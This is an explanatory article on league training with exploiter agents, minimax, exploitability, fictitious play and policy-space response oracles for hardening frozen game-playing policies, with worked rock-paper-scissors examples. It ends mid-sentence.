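# League training with exploiter agents to harden fixed policies before deployment

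## Frozen policies, exploiters and exploitability

League training prepares an AI agent for its opponents by training it in a population, called a league, of learning agents and stored copies of earlier agents, which serve as training opponents. One member, the main agent, trains to beat everyone and is the one the developers eventually release. Other members, called exploiters, train only to beat one particular agent or group of agents, however badly they do against anyone else. An exploiter that succeeds during training exposes a weakness while the developers can still train it away. The method became widely known through AlphaStar, the program with which DeepMind reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Its ideas come mostly from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

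### Why developers freeze a policy

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action an agent can take, based on what the agent has observed. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A policy is frozen if its parameters don't change after release.

Developers freeze policies mainly so that the policy they tested is the one that runs. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the separation of development from use part of a larger argument about AI safety. Drexler argues that learning and competent performance go together in people, but engineers routinely separate them. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from a reward signal, needs the reward only during training and acts without it afterwards.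 Each released version can therefore be "a fixed, stable software object", which makes extensive testing before release easier. An agent that kept learning after deployment could start to behave differently from how it behaved in testing.

Freezing applies to one version of a product, and a product can go through many versions. Drexler expects developers to pool the experience of many deployed copies, train an upgrade centrally, test it and send it out. Between upgrades, an opponent can study a policy that does not change, although some agents do change their behaviour in that time, for instance by keeping a memory of earlier encounters. *The Compleat Strategyst*, an early primer on game theory, already warned that an intelligent opponent may discover your plan and set a trap for the particular choice you have made.

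An opponent can automate the search for weaknesses in a frozen policy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that fixing one player's policy turns the game into a single-agent problem for the other player. The frozen policy becomes part of the environment, so an attacker can use standard reinforcement learning to look for a way to beat it for as long as they like, and what they learn stays valid. Timbers and colleagues mention bots in games and automated trading strategies among the targets.

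### Best responses and the minimax theorem

The simplest setting for this problem is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player uses policy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses policy $\sigma$, the player's average payoff is $u(\pi,\sigma)$ and the opponent's is $-u(\pi,\sigma)$. The best response to $\pi$ is the policy $\sigma$ that earns the opponent the most, so it minimizes $u(\pi,\sigma)$. Training an exploiter is an attempt to find or approximate this best response.

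A player may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over strategies from which the player draws one for each play. For games with many moves, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) defines a strategy as a probability distribution over actions at every information set. An information set is a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart because they differ only in cards it cannot see. A strategy defined this way is the same kind of object as a policy.

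A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give the players the same average payoffs. The first player's average payoff is the value of the game, $v$.

John von Neumann published the theorem that ties these notions together in 1928. As Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann’s Minimax Theorem* sets it out, it covers every two-player zero-sum game in which each player has a finite list of strategies. In symbols, with $\pi$ and $\sigma$ free to be mixed:

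$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)=\min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi}u(\pi,\sigma)=v$$

The two sides differ in who commits first. On the left, the first player announces a policy and the opponent replies knowing it. On the right, the opponent announces a policy and the first player replies. Without randomisation, the order can matter a great deal. For example, a player who announces "rock" in rock-paper-scissors loses every game. The order stops mattering when players can use mixed strategies. Freezing and releasing a policy means committing first, and the theorem implies that this does not lower the player's expected payoff if the policy is an equilibrium policy.

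For such a policy $\pi^*$, the guarantee is $u(\pi^*,\sigma)\ge v$ for every $\sigma$. The inequality in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) ranges over every policy open to the opponent, so it covers attacks that nobody has yet thought of. It also covers adaptive opponents, because an opponent who changes tactics from game to game picks a different $\sigma$ each time, and no choice earns more than the opponent's share of the value. The guarantee holds even if developers publish the parameters and the attacker has unlimited computing power, as long as the attacker cannot see the outcomes of the random draws before choosing.

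In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the game's value on average, but that value need not be zero. Bowling and colleagues proved that heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, favours the dealer, so a perfect player in the other seat still loses on average to a perfect dealer. Alternating seats removes the advantage, and *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) does this for turn-based games by counting one game from each seat. Because the guarantee applies only to averages, an equilibrium policy can still lose any particular game. The guarantee generally fails in games with more players or partly shared interests.

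Most policies are not equilibrium policies, and exploitability measures how far they fall short:

$$\varepsilon(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can win. It is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for any policy that some opponent can push below the value. The same pair of policies can come out twice as exploitable in one paper as in another because definitions differ. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) scores each player's policy separately, as the formula above does. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* adds the two players' shortfalls together, while Timbers and colleagues divide that sum by the number of players.

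### A worked example

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0. If a developer freezes a policy that plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, an opponent who always plays paper beats rock in half of all games, loses to scissors in a fifth and ties the rest. The opponent gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game on average.

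| Opponent always plays | Opponent's average gain against the 0.5/0.3/0.2 policy | Opponent's average gain against the uniform policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.1 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.2 | 0 |

An opponent who mixes throws earns a weighted average of the figures in a column, which cannot exceed the largest figure. Constant paper is therefore a best response to the biased policy, whose exploitability is 0.3. A person who leaned towards rock would eventually notice the losses and change, but the frozen policy keeps losing about 300 points per thousand games.

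The uniform policy plays each throw with probability one third. Every constant opponent wins a third of the games and loses a third on average, so every other opponent also breaks even on average. The policy's exploitability is therefore zero, and its owner could publish it without giving opponents an advantage.

### Safety from exploitation and exploiting others

The uniform policy only ties with an opponent who always plays rock, though that opponent is very easy to beat. Timbers and colleagues mention this shortcoming in a footnote. Even the biased policy does better against that opponent, winning 0.1 a game.

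A player can aim to give opponents nothing to exploit or to take as much as possible from the opponents it actually meets, and these aims conflict. Suppose a player throws paper outright with probability $p$ and plays uniformly the rest of the time. This earns $p$ a game against constant rock but loses $p$ a game against constant scissors, and the player's exploitability is $p$. Any increase in profit against the rock player therefore raises exploitability by the same amount, and the developers of a frozen policy have to choose between the two before they know who the opponents will be.

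Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because no throw is a mistake against the uniform policy. In poker some plays are bad, and an equilibrium policy profits from them without adapting to the opponent. Timbers and colleagues measured this profit using policies from CFR+, an algorithm that computes close approximations to an equilibrium. They matched these policies against a standard reinforcement learning agent that was, by their calculations, highly exploitable. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, the near-equilibrium policy won about 30% of what a best response could have won. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, it won 87%. How much of the possible winnings an equilibrium policy fails to win evidently depends heavily on the game and the opponent.

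League training with exploiters serves the first aim by trying to produce a policy that others cannot beat. A developer who also wants to exploit weak opponents will have to use another method or accept a policy that is itself somewhat exploitable.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

The obvious way to train an agent without outside opponents is self-play, which repeatedly trains a new version to beat the current one and then replaces the current one with it. Whether this makes progress depends on whether the game is transitive. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a symmetric two-player zero-sum game transitive if, whenever policy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In a non-transitive game, this fails for at least one set of three policies, and cycles can appear in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

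*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter version of transitivity that explains why self-play often works. A game is transitive in this sense if every agent has a rating $f$ and the result between two agents $a$ and $b$ is the difference $f(a)-f(b)$. Training then amounts to raising one number, and the agent can train against any opponent. Chess's Elo ratings are similar, but the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the rating difference. Under this model, an agent learns almost nothing from a much weaker opponent, since it already wins nearly every game and small improvements barely change its win rate. Self-play solves this by always supplying an opponent of about the agent's own strength.

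Self-play against the latest version assumes that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. If each round finds an exact best response to the current policy, the first round replaces the biased rock-paper-scissors policy with constant paper, which beats it by 0.3 a game. But constant scissors beats constant paper every time, so the new policy's exploitability is 1, more than three times that of the policy it replaced. The next rounds produce constant scissors, constant rock and then constant paper again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A developer who watched only the win rate against the previous version would see progress in every round.

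Most real games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* separates the two differently, by sorting strategies into ranked clusters. A cluster's rank reflects strength, and its size reflects how much cycling occurs at that level. In a game with both parts, an agent can grow stronger in general and still develop, or regain, a weakness to one particular style of play.

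Cycles often arise in games where players move at the same time or hide information from each other, such as poker and StarCraft. For games like chess and Go, where both players see everything, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports a proof that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium. In games with hidden information, it adds, self-play can oscillate or cycle instead and leave policies that are easy to exploit. The convergence result offers only limited reassurance, because it describes the limit of training and developers release networks that have trained for a finite time. Balduzzi and colleagues define their games over pairs of trained agents, so the agents' own limitations are part of the game. Under this definition, imperfect Go programs can beat one another in a cycle even though perfect play in Go has no such cycle.

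### From exact solutions to trained approximations

A developer who can compute an exact equilibrium policy for a two-player zero-sum game can freeze and publish it without worrying about exploiters. This is feasible for small games, but the number of deterministic strategies grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Leduc poker has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 deterministic strategies, by the count of Bowling and colleagues. Better algorithms work through the information sets instead of listing every strategy, which brought heads-up limit hold'em, with about 3 × 10^14 information sets, within reach. The computation in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) took 68 days on 4,800 CPUs.

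Even that solution is approximate, though the remaining error is tiny. To set an acceptable level of error, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who always plays the best possible counter-strategy, at 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Over such a lifetime, luck still shifts the average result by roughly a thousandth of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. A policy whose exploitability is below that amount has at least one chance in twenty of finishing the lifetime ahead of its worst possible opponent, so the minimax guarantee holds for practical purposes.

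Nothing similar is in sight for larger games. Timbers and colleagues put no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, at around 10^160 decision points and Go at about 10^170. Nobody can compute an exact best response to a policy in games that large, let alone an equilibrium, so developers cannot measure a policy's exploitability before releasing it. They have only a trained approximation of an equilibrium and a record of the opponents it has beaten.

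That record can mislead. In a population of only rock and paper players, paper looks like the best policy, and the results give no sign that scissors exists. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions about a game, results among a finite set of agents do not support strong conclusions about all possible agents. A league's exploiters search for the missing counter-strategies, but with limited resources. An attacker's resources are limited too, whereas exploitability assumes a perfect opponent. As Timbers and colleagues observe, a strong chess program with a single losing line therefore scores as badly as one that always resigns, even though that line may take enormous effort to find.

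Much therefore depends on how the policy performs against a fresh exploiter, an opponent trained after the policy is frozen. When a game is too large to solve, how well does offline training against other exploiters protect the policy from this one?

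## Fictitious play and self-play against past opponents

In rock-paper-scissors, self-play against the latest version cycles because each new version learns to beat only its predecessor. The oldest remedy is to respond to the whole history of play. George W. Brown published one such procedure, fictitious play, in 1951 as a way to find the value of a zero-sum game. Two players play the game repeatedly, and in each round, each player plays the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, as if the opponent were drawing from a fixed mixed strategy.

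### Brown's rule, worked by hand

Let $\bar\pi_t$ be a player's average policy after $t$ rounds and $b_{t+1}$ the best response the player chooses next. The new average is then

$$\bar\pi_{t+1}=\frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar\pi_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,b_{t+1}$$

The average weights every round equally, so a new action enters it with weight $1/(t+1)$. If that weight were 1, the average would contain only the latest action, and the rule would become self-play against the latest version.

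Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players update in turn. Almost all later work has them update simultaneously, as does the table. Both players throw rock in round 1 and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, so they always face the same history and make the same throw, and the table needs only one set of counts. Each throw's score is the total a player would have won by making that throw in every round so far. Both players next make the throw with the highest score. Dividing that score by the number of rounds gives the exploitability of the average strategy.

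| Round | Throw | Counts (rock, paper, scissors) | Scores (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 0.29 |
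| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.22 |

After round 4, for example, the record holds one rock and three papers. Scissors would have lost once and won three times, for a score of 2, so both players switch to scissors. They play it for five rounds, until rock's score catches up, and then play seven rounds of rock, nine of paper and eleven of scissors. The throws cycle forever, as in ordinary self-play, but each run lasts two rounds longer than the one before because a longer record takes more rounds to change which throw scores best.

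The average meanwhile approaches one third for each throw. The formula in Wang's (2025) *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* gives counts of 8, 12 and 16 after 36 rounds; 280, 300 and 320 after 900; and 29,800, 30,000 and 30,200 after 90,000. The exploitability of the average falls from 0.022 after 900 rounds to 0.0022 after 90,000, so a hundred times as many rounds cut it to a tenth. The current throw is as exploitable in round 90,000 as in round 1, because anyone who knows it wins every time.

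### How fast the average converges

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that Brown's procedure converges in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The most an opponent can win against either player's average strategy approaches the value of the game to that opponent, so the exploitability of both averages goes to zero. The proof covers simultaneous and alternating updates and any way of breaking ties. At every round, the worst-case payoffs of the two averages bracket the value of the game, so a narrow bracket means that both averages have low exploitability. Computing this bracket requires exact best responses. In a game too large for those, a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how much an opponent can win.

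Robinson gave no convergence rate, but later authors derived one from her proof, which works by induction on smaller games with one strategy removed. Convergence is usually measured by the duality gap, the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. If the players have $m$ and $n$ strategies, the gap after $t$ rounds is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds when each player has three strategies, and about 262,000 times as many when each has ten. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every game, so that halving the bound would take four times as many rounds regardless of the number of strategies. The rock-paper-scissors example above converges at this rate.

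Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, studied a game in which each player picks one of $n$ numbers and the first player wins 1 if they match. They showed that the gap can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$ if an adversary breaks every tie. This left open whether the conjecture holds without adversarial tie-breaking, and a fixed tie-breaking order does restore Karlin's rate in the matching game. Wang then coupled three copies of rock-paper-scissors into a game with ten actions per player, where no ties occur after the first round and the gap still shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$.

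Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to a family of games. For every whole number $k\ge 2$, they built a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player and a gap of order $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first round, so no single exponent covers all games. In the game with 76 actions per player ($k=8$), halving the gap eventually takes about 256 times as many rounds.

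These games were built to be difficult, and fictitious play may converge faster in typical ones. In preliminary simulations by Daskalakis and Pan on games with random payoffs, it appeared to converge at Karlin's rate. But nobody has a general description of the games in which that rate holds, so a developer cannot tell from the number of rounds alone how exploitable an average strategy still is.

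The developer also can't wait for the average to stop moving. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some zero-sum games with many equilibria, the average approaches the set of equilibria but never settles on one of them. This doesn't weaken security, because every equilibrium policy in the set gives the same guarantee. Outside zero-sum games, the average may not even approach the set. Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which the averages cycle.

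Fictitious play converges slowly partly because it moves in discrete steps. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), a continuous-time version converges at rate $1/t$. Researchers have also tried adding lookahead to the discrete version. In anticipatory fictitious play, for instance, each player responds to the history plus the action the opponent would have taken next.

### Fictitious self-play in games with many moves

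Brown's rule treats a strategy as a single choice. In a sequential game, a deterministic strategy specifies an action for every situation, and there are usually far too many such strategies to list. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) showed how to run the procedure on policies, which only require action probabilities at each information set.

Averaging the policies is tricky. Suppose a poker program has two stored policies. Policy A opens with a bet 90% of the time and folds if the opponent raises. Policy B opens with a bet 10% of the time and always calls a raise. If the program tosses a coin before each game to choose between them, it will be following A in 90% of the games where it bets and faces a raise, so it will fold in 90% of them. Averaging the two folding probabilities directly would give 50%, which is a different policy that the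 convergence theorem doesn't cover.

The correct average weights each policy by how likely that policy was to reach the situation:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,x_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_k w_k\,x_k(s)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of stored policy $\pi_k$, and $x_k(s)$ is the product of the probabilities that $\pi_k$ gives to the player's own actions leading to information set $s$. Against any opponent, the resulting single policy produces the same distribution of games as drawing a stored policy before each game. This holds only if the player remembers everything it has seen and done during the game.

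Exact fictitious play has to go through every state of the game in every round. Fictitious self-play avoids this by approximating the computation with machine learning. It uses reinforcement learning to seek a best response to the opponents' average strategy, and supervised learning to fit the agent's own average strategy from records of its play. The convergence guarantee still holds when best responses are imperfect, as long as their errors shrink to zero over time.

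That requirement is easier to meet because the opponent's average barely changes from one round to the next. Heinrich and colleagues show that if a response falls short of the best by $\epsilon$ and the next policy enters the average with weight $\alpha$, the old response falls short by at most $\epsilon+\alpha(R-\epsilon)$ against the new average, where $R$ is the range of payoffs. Each round can therefore start from the previous solution and only has to improve it a little. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network's errors will go to zero.

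### The neural version

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) gave each agent two neural networks. The best-response network was trained by reinforcement learning on recent games against the other agents. The average network was trained to imitate the actions the agent took throughout training while following its best-response network.

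No agent can store every past action, so it keeps the examples for imitation in a reservoir, a fixed-size memory whose replacement rule gives every past example the same chance of being retained. This preserves the equal weights of Brown's rule. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a memory of only recent examples, training in Leduc poker diverged.

Before each game, an agent chooses its best-response network with probability $\eta$ and its average network otherwise. Agents use both because playing only their averages would give the average networks no new best-response play to imitate, while playing only best responses would mean their opponents were again training against the latest behaviour. Heinrich and Silver set $\eta$ to 0.1, and found that progress in Leduc stalled when $\eta$ was 0.5.

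Heinrich and Silver also tried an ordinary reinforcement learning agent while a separate network recorded its average behaviour without influencing its play. That average did not approach an equilibrium, which they attributed to the narrow, repetitive experience such agents generate.

Storing snapshots of ordinary self-play and averaging them afterwards can fail even when every snapshot is an exact best response to the one before. Suppose that winning with rock scores 2 points, any other win scores 1, and the loser loses the same amount. Self-play against the latest version still cycles through paper, scissors and rock equally often, so the average plays each one third of the time. The equilibrium of this game is one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors, and an opponent who always throws rock wins a third of a point per game against the uniform average. To reach the equilibrium,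 the agents have to train against the average while it forms.

### Deploying the average or the last policy

Robinson's guarantee applies only to the average strategy. The latest best response is usually deterministic, so a developer who releases it has in effect released a player that always makes the same throw. Other equilibrium-finding methods have the same problem. Walton and Lisy (2021) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* that Deep CFR, a neural relative of the algorithm that solved limit hold'em, keeps a separate policy network because only its average strategy converges.

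A developer can deploy the average by storing every best response, drawing one at random before each game and playing it to the end. This keeps whatever guarantee the average has but requires storing a network for every round of training. If the program instead draws again at every move, it plays the wrong average, as in the poker example. If the developer draws once at release and ships that policy to everyone, attackers face a single best response.

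The alternative is to distil the average into one network, as neural fictitious self-play does. This needs fewer resources to run, but imitation errors reintroduce exploitability. If the distilled policy's behaviour over a whole game departs from the average's with probability at most $\delta$, its exploitability can be higher by up to $\delta R$. Small errors add up over a long game, so a 1% chance of a wrong action at each of 100 decisions gives a 63% chance of at least one per game. Most of these errors may be harmless, but an attacker will look for the harmful ones.

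The errors are also likely to be largest where attackers can exploit them most. Heinrich and colleagues prove that an agent can learn its average strategy from samples of play, but they assume that the opponents in those samples play every available action with nonzero probability. Real training opponents may never make certain moves. A new exploiter that makes them can lead the distilled network into situations for which it has few or no examples to imitate.

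Another shortcut is to always take the average network's most probable action, but this removes the randomisation that the guarantee depends on. With the 280, 300 and 320 throws of the earlier example, the resulting policy would always play scissors. In limit hold'em, Heinrich and Silver found that this shortcut lost less to a strong poker program than the average itself did, so a developer who tested only against that program would prefer it.

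### Why equal weights harden a policy slowly

The average also serves as the opponent during training, where its equal weights are a serious drawback. Suppose the record contains 100 opponents, and one of them beats the current policy every time. Learning to beat that opponent turns a loss of 1 into a win of 1 in 1% of games, a gain of 0.02 per game. If this lowers the policy's score against the other 99 by slightly more than 0.02 per game, the best response to the average keeps the weakness. An attacker who knows about the weakness will exploit it to win a full point in every game.

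Fictitious play eventually corrects this, because the opponent keeps playing the counter-strategy as long as it remains the best response, and its share of the record grows. But after 1,000 rounds without it, the opponent must play it about 111 times in a row before it makes up a tenth of the record. A round of rock-paper-scissors takes almost no computation, but in a large game each round may need a lot of further training. Important strategies can also appear very late. Daskalakis and Pan cite a proof that the number of rounds before either player uses any equilibrium action can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description, even though the average payoffs may converge quickly.

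Equal weights also keep weak opponents from early training in the record permanently, and a strong agent learns little from beating them. Giving recent opponents more weight helps only up to a point. When Heinrich and Silver gave each new policy a constant weight in the exact version of the algorithm, exploitability fell faster at first and then levelled off. Old opponents lose weight in such an average, and a policy can become vulnerable to them again. An opponent's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, so AlphaStar's developers matched the main agent more often against opponents it still lost to.

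## Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play weights all past opponents equally, even those the current policy beats easily. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, instead computes the weights from the results of play. It keeps a population of strategies for each player and solves the smaller game in which players may use only those strategies. An oracle, which is any procedure that computes best responses, then finds the best strategy against this solution, which joins the population. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended the method to games too large for exact computation and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO hardens a mixture of policies by repeatedly training an exploiter against it and adding that exploiter to the population.

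### The loop

Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, set out the loop in a form that also covers double oracle:

1. Play every policy in one player's population against every policy in the other's, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which players may choose only policies from the table. The solution gives each player a meta-strategy, which is a mixture over that player's population.
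3. Train a best response to the opponent's meta-strategy, with every policy in the full game allowed.
4. Add the response to the population, fill in the new table entries and return to step 2. Stop when neither player's response gains anything.

In a two-player zero-sum game with populations $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$, the equilibrium meta-strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ solve

$$\max_{\sigma_1\in\Delta(\Pi_1)}\;\min_{\sigma_2\in\Delta(\Pi_2)}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=w$$

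where $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of mixtures over a population and $w$ is the value of the restricted game. The first player's new policy maximizes $u(\pi,\sigma_2)$ over all policies $\pi$, and the second player's minimizes $u(\sigma_1,\pi)$.

Solving the payoff table takes little compute, but filling it in can take a lot. If each player has 50 policies, adding one to each population creates 101 new pairings. Playing 1,000 games per pairing requires 101,000 games, and each average payoff still has a standard error of up to about 0.03 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

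PSRO also lets the developer choose the rule that turns the table into a meta-strategy. PSRO becomes self-play against the latest version if the rule puts all the weight on the newest policy, fictitious play if it weights all policies equally, and double oracle if it uses equilibrium weights. Lanctot and colleagues approximated the equilibrium with projected replicator dynamics, which gradually shifts weight towards policies with above-average payoffs but keeps some weight on every policy.

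The policies don't have to be neural networks either. In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the loop with programs written by a language model. One player's programs solved packing and routing problems, and the other's generated problem instances that the current solvers handled badly.

### Rock-paper-scissors from rock alone

Rock-paper-scissors treats both players alike, so a single population can serve for both. Suppose it starts with only rock.

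| Population | Restricted game | Meta-strategy | Best response in the full game | Its gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always a tie | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper beats rock | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | The full game | One third each | None gains | 0 |

Until scissors is added, the meta-strategies are the same as the policies in self-play against the latest version, but rock stays in the population with a weight of zero. Once scissors is added, rock is the only stored strategy that beats it, so the next solution gives rock a positive weight again. Self-play has discarded rock by then and starts another cycle. Fictitious play also keeps rock in its average, but that average still had an exploitability of 0.0022 after 90,000 rounds, while double oracle reaches zero exploitability after two additions.

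### When a small population is enough

The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors uses all three strategies, so the population ends up including every strategy in the game. Suppose each player must also choose a number of points, from 0 to 9, to give to the opponent along with the throw. There are now 30 strategies, but 27 of them are strictly dominated, meaning that each does worse than the same throw without a gift, whatever the opponent does. The population can start with one of the worst strategies, rock with a gift of 9.

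| Strategy that has just joined | Meta-strategy | Best response in the full game | Its gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock with a gift of 9 | Rock with a gift of 9 | Paper, no gift | 10 |
| Paper, no gift | Paper, no gift | Scissors, no gift | 1 |
| Scissors, no gift | Scissors, no gift | Rock, no gift | 1 |
| Rock, no gift | One third each of the throws without gifts | None gains | 0 |

A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so the loop never adds the other 26 and ends with 4 strategies out of 30. If players could give away up to 999 points, it would end with 4 out of 3,000.

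The strategies that matter in a real game are harder to identify, but there may still be few of them. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) cites evidence that many benchmark games have small sets of effective strategies. Double oracle is useful in such games because it never has to list the other strategies.

### What the guarantee covers

With exact best responses, double oracle always ends at a Nash equilibrium of a finite game. Any response that improves on a player's restricted equilibrium payoff must be new to the population, because no strategy already in it is a profitable deviation. The game has finitely many deterministic strategies, so the additions eventually stop. At that point, no strategy in the full game gains against either meta-strategy, so the two meta-strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

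PSRO uses reinforcement learning to find a response instead of computing the exact best response. If every learned response earns within $\epsilon$ of the best possible one, then neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating when the loop stops. But in a large game nobody knows $\epsilon$. When no learned response gains anything, the mixture may be sound or the learner may have missed its weakness, and the training log looks the same in both cases.

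If the learner fails to find scissors in the second round of the rock-paper-scissors run, the loop stops with a policy that always plays paper, and any opponent who plays scissors beats it every time. In practice a learner would find scissors, but in a game like StarCraft it can easily miss a winning reply, which may take a long sequence of precise moves that earns no reward until the end.

A developer can repeat the search from different random starting points, but failed searches are weak evidence that the policy has no weaknesses. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain weakness, 20 attempts will all miss it about 12% of the time. The attempts may also share a blind spot, which would make missing it more likely.

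The payoff table adds a smaller error. If each entry is off by at most $\delta$, a player can gain up to $2\delta$ by switching to another policy already in the population. Playing more games reduces this error, but it can't uncover policies missing from the table.

### How large the population can get

The guarantee sets no useful limit on the number of iterations. For example, suppose two players each write down a 20-digit binary number, one digit at a time and without seeing the other's. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to write the highest possible number.

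Double oracle converges very slowly if it starts from zero. The highest number in the population beats all the others, so the meta-strategy always plays it, and the best response is the next number up. The population has to grow to include all 1,048,576 numbers, and until it does, an opponent can win 2 points a game. Other meta-strategies don't help. If $m$ is the highest number with positive weight, then $m+1$ earns more than 1 point on average and anything higher earns exactly 1, so no best response is higher than $m+1$.

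Without the bonus for winning by exactly one, every higher number would be an equally good response. An oracle that picked the highest would finish in one step, while one that picked the lowest would still go through them all. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves exponential lower bounds on double oracle's performance in two broad classes of sequential games. These bounds also depend on which equilibrium or best response the algorithm picks when there are several.

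In some games, the choice of meta-strategy makes PSRO slow. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study rules that compute the meta-strategy from the restricted payoff table alone. They prove that for any such rule, any starting strategy and any $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy, even with exact best responses. The table contains nothing about strategies outside the population, so there can always be a game in which the best response beats the current meta-strategy but contributes little to an equilibrium.

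They also prove that, for odd $S$, some of these games with an equilibrium that uses $S$ strategies can be solved in at most $S+2$ iterations by a rule designed for that particular game. With 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses only one, that means at most 3 iterations instead of at least 99. The faster rule needs payoffs from the full game, which nobody has for a large game, so it isn't a practical method. But the result suggests that PSRO could need far fewer policies if it had some information about opponents outside the population.

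### Why exploitability can rise during training

Developers usually stop PSRO long before it converges, and the mixture they stop with can be worse than the one they started with. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a three-strategy game. These payoffs reproduce the paper's figures: B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A and C tie. The population starts with A.

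| Population | Double oracle's mixture | Exploitability | Anytime mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| A, B | B | 2 | 2/3 A, 1/3 B | 2/3 |
| A, B, C | C | 0 | C | 0 |

After B joins the restricted game, playing A has no benefit there, so double oracle drops it. An opponent who knows C can now win 2 points a game, twice the previous maximum. McAleer and colleagues add the two players' exploitabilities, so their figures are twice those in the table. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) warns that in larger games exploitability can rise arbitrarily before convergence.

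McAleer and colleagues' remedy, anytime double oracle, changes the restricted game. A player still has to mix policies from its own population, but the opponent may use any policy in the full game. The solution is the least exploitable mixture that the population allows. Adding a policy can only widen the player's choice, so

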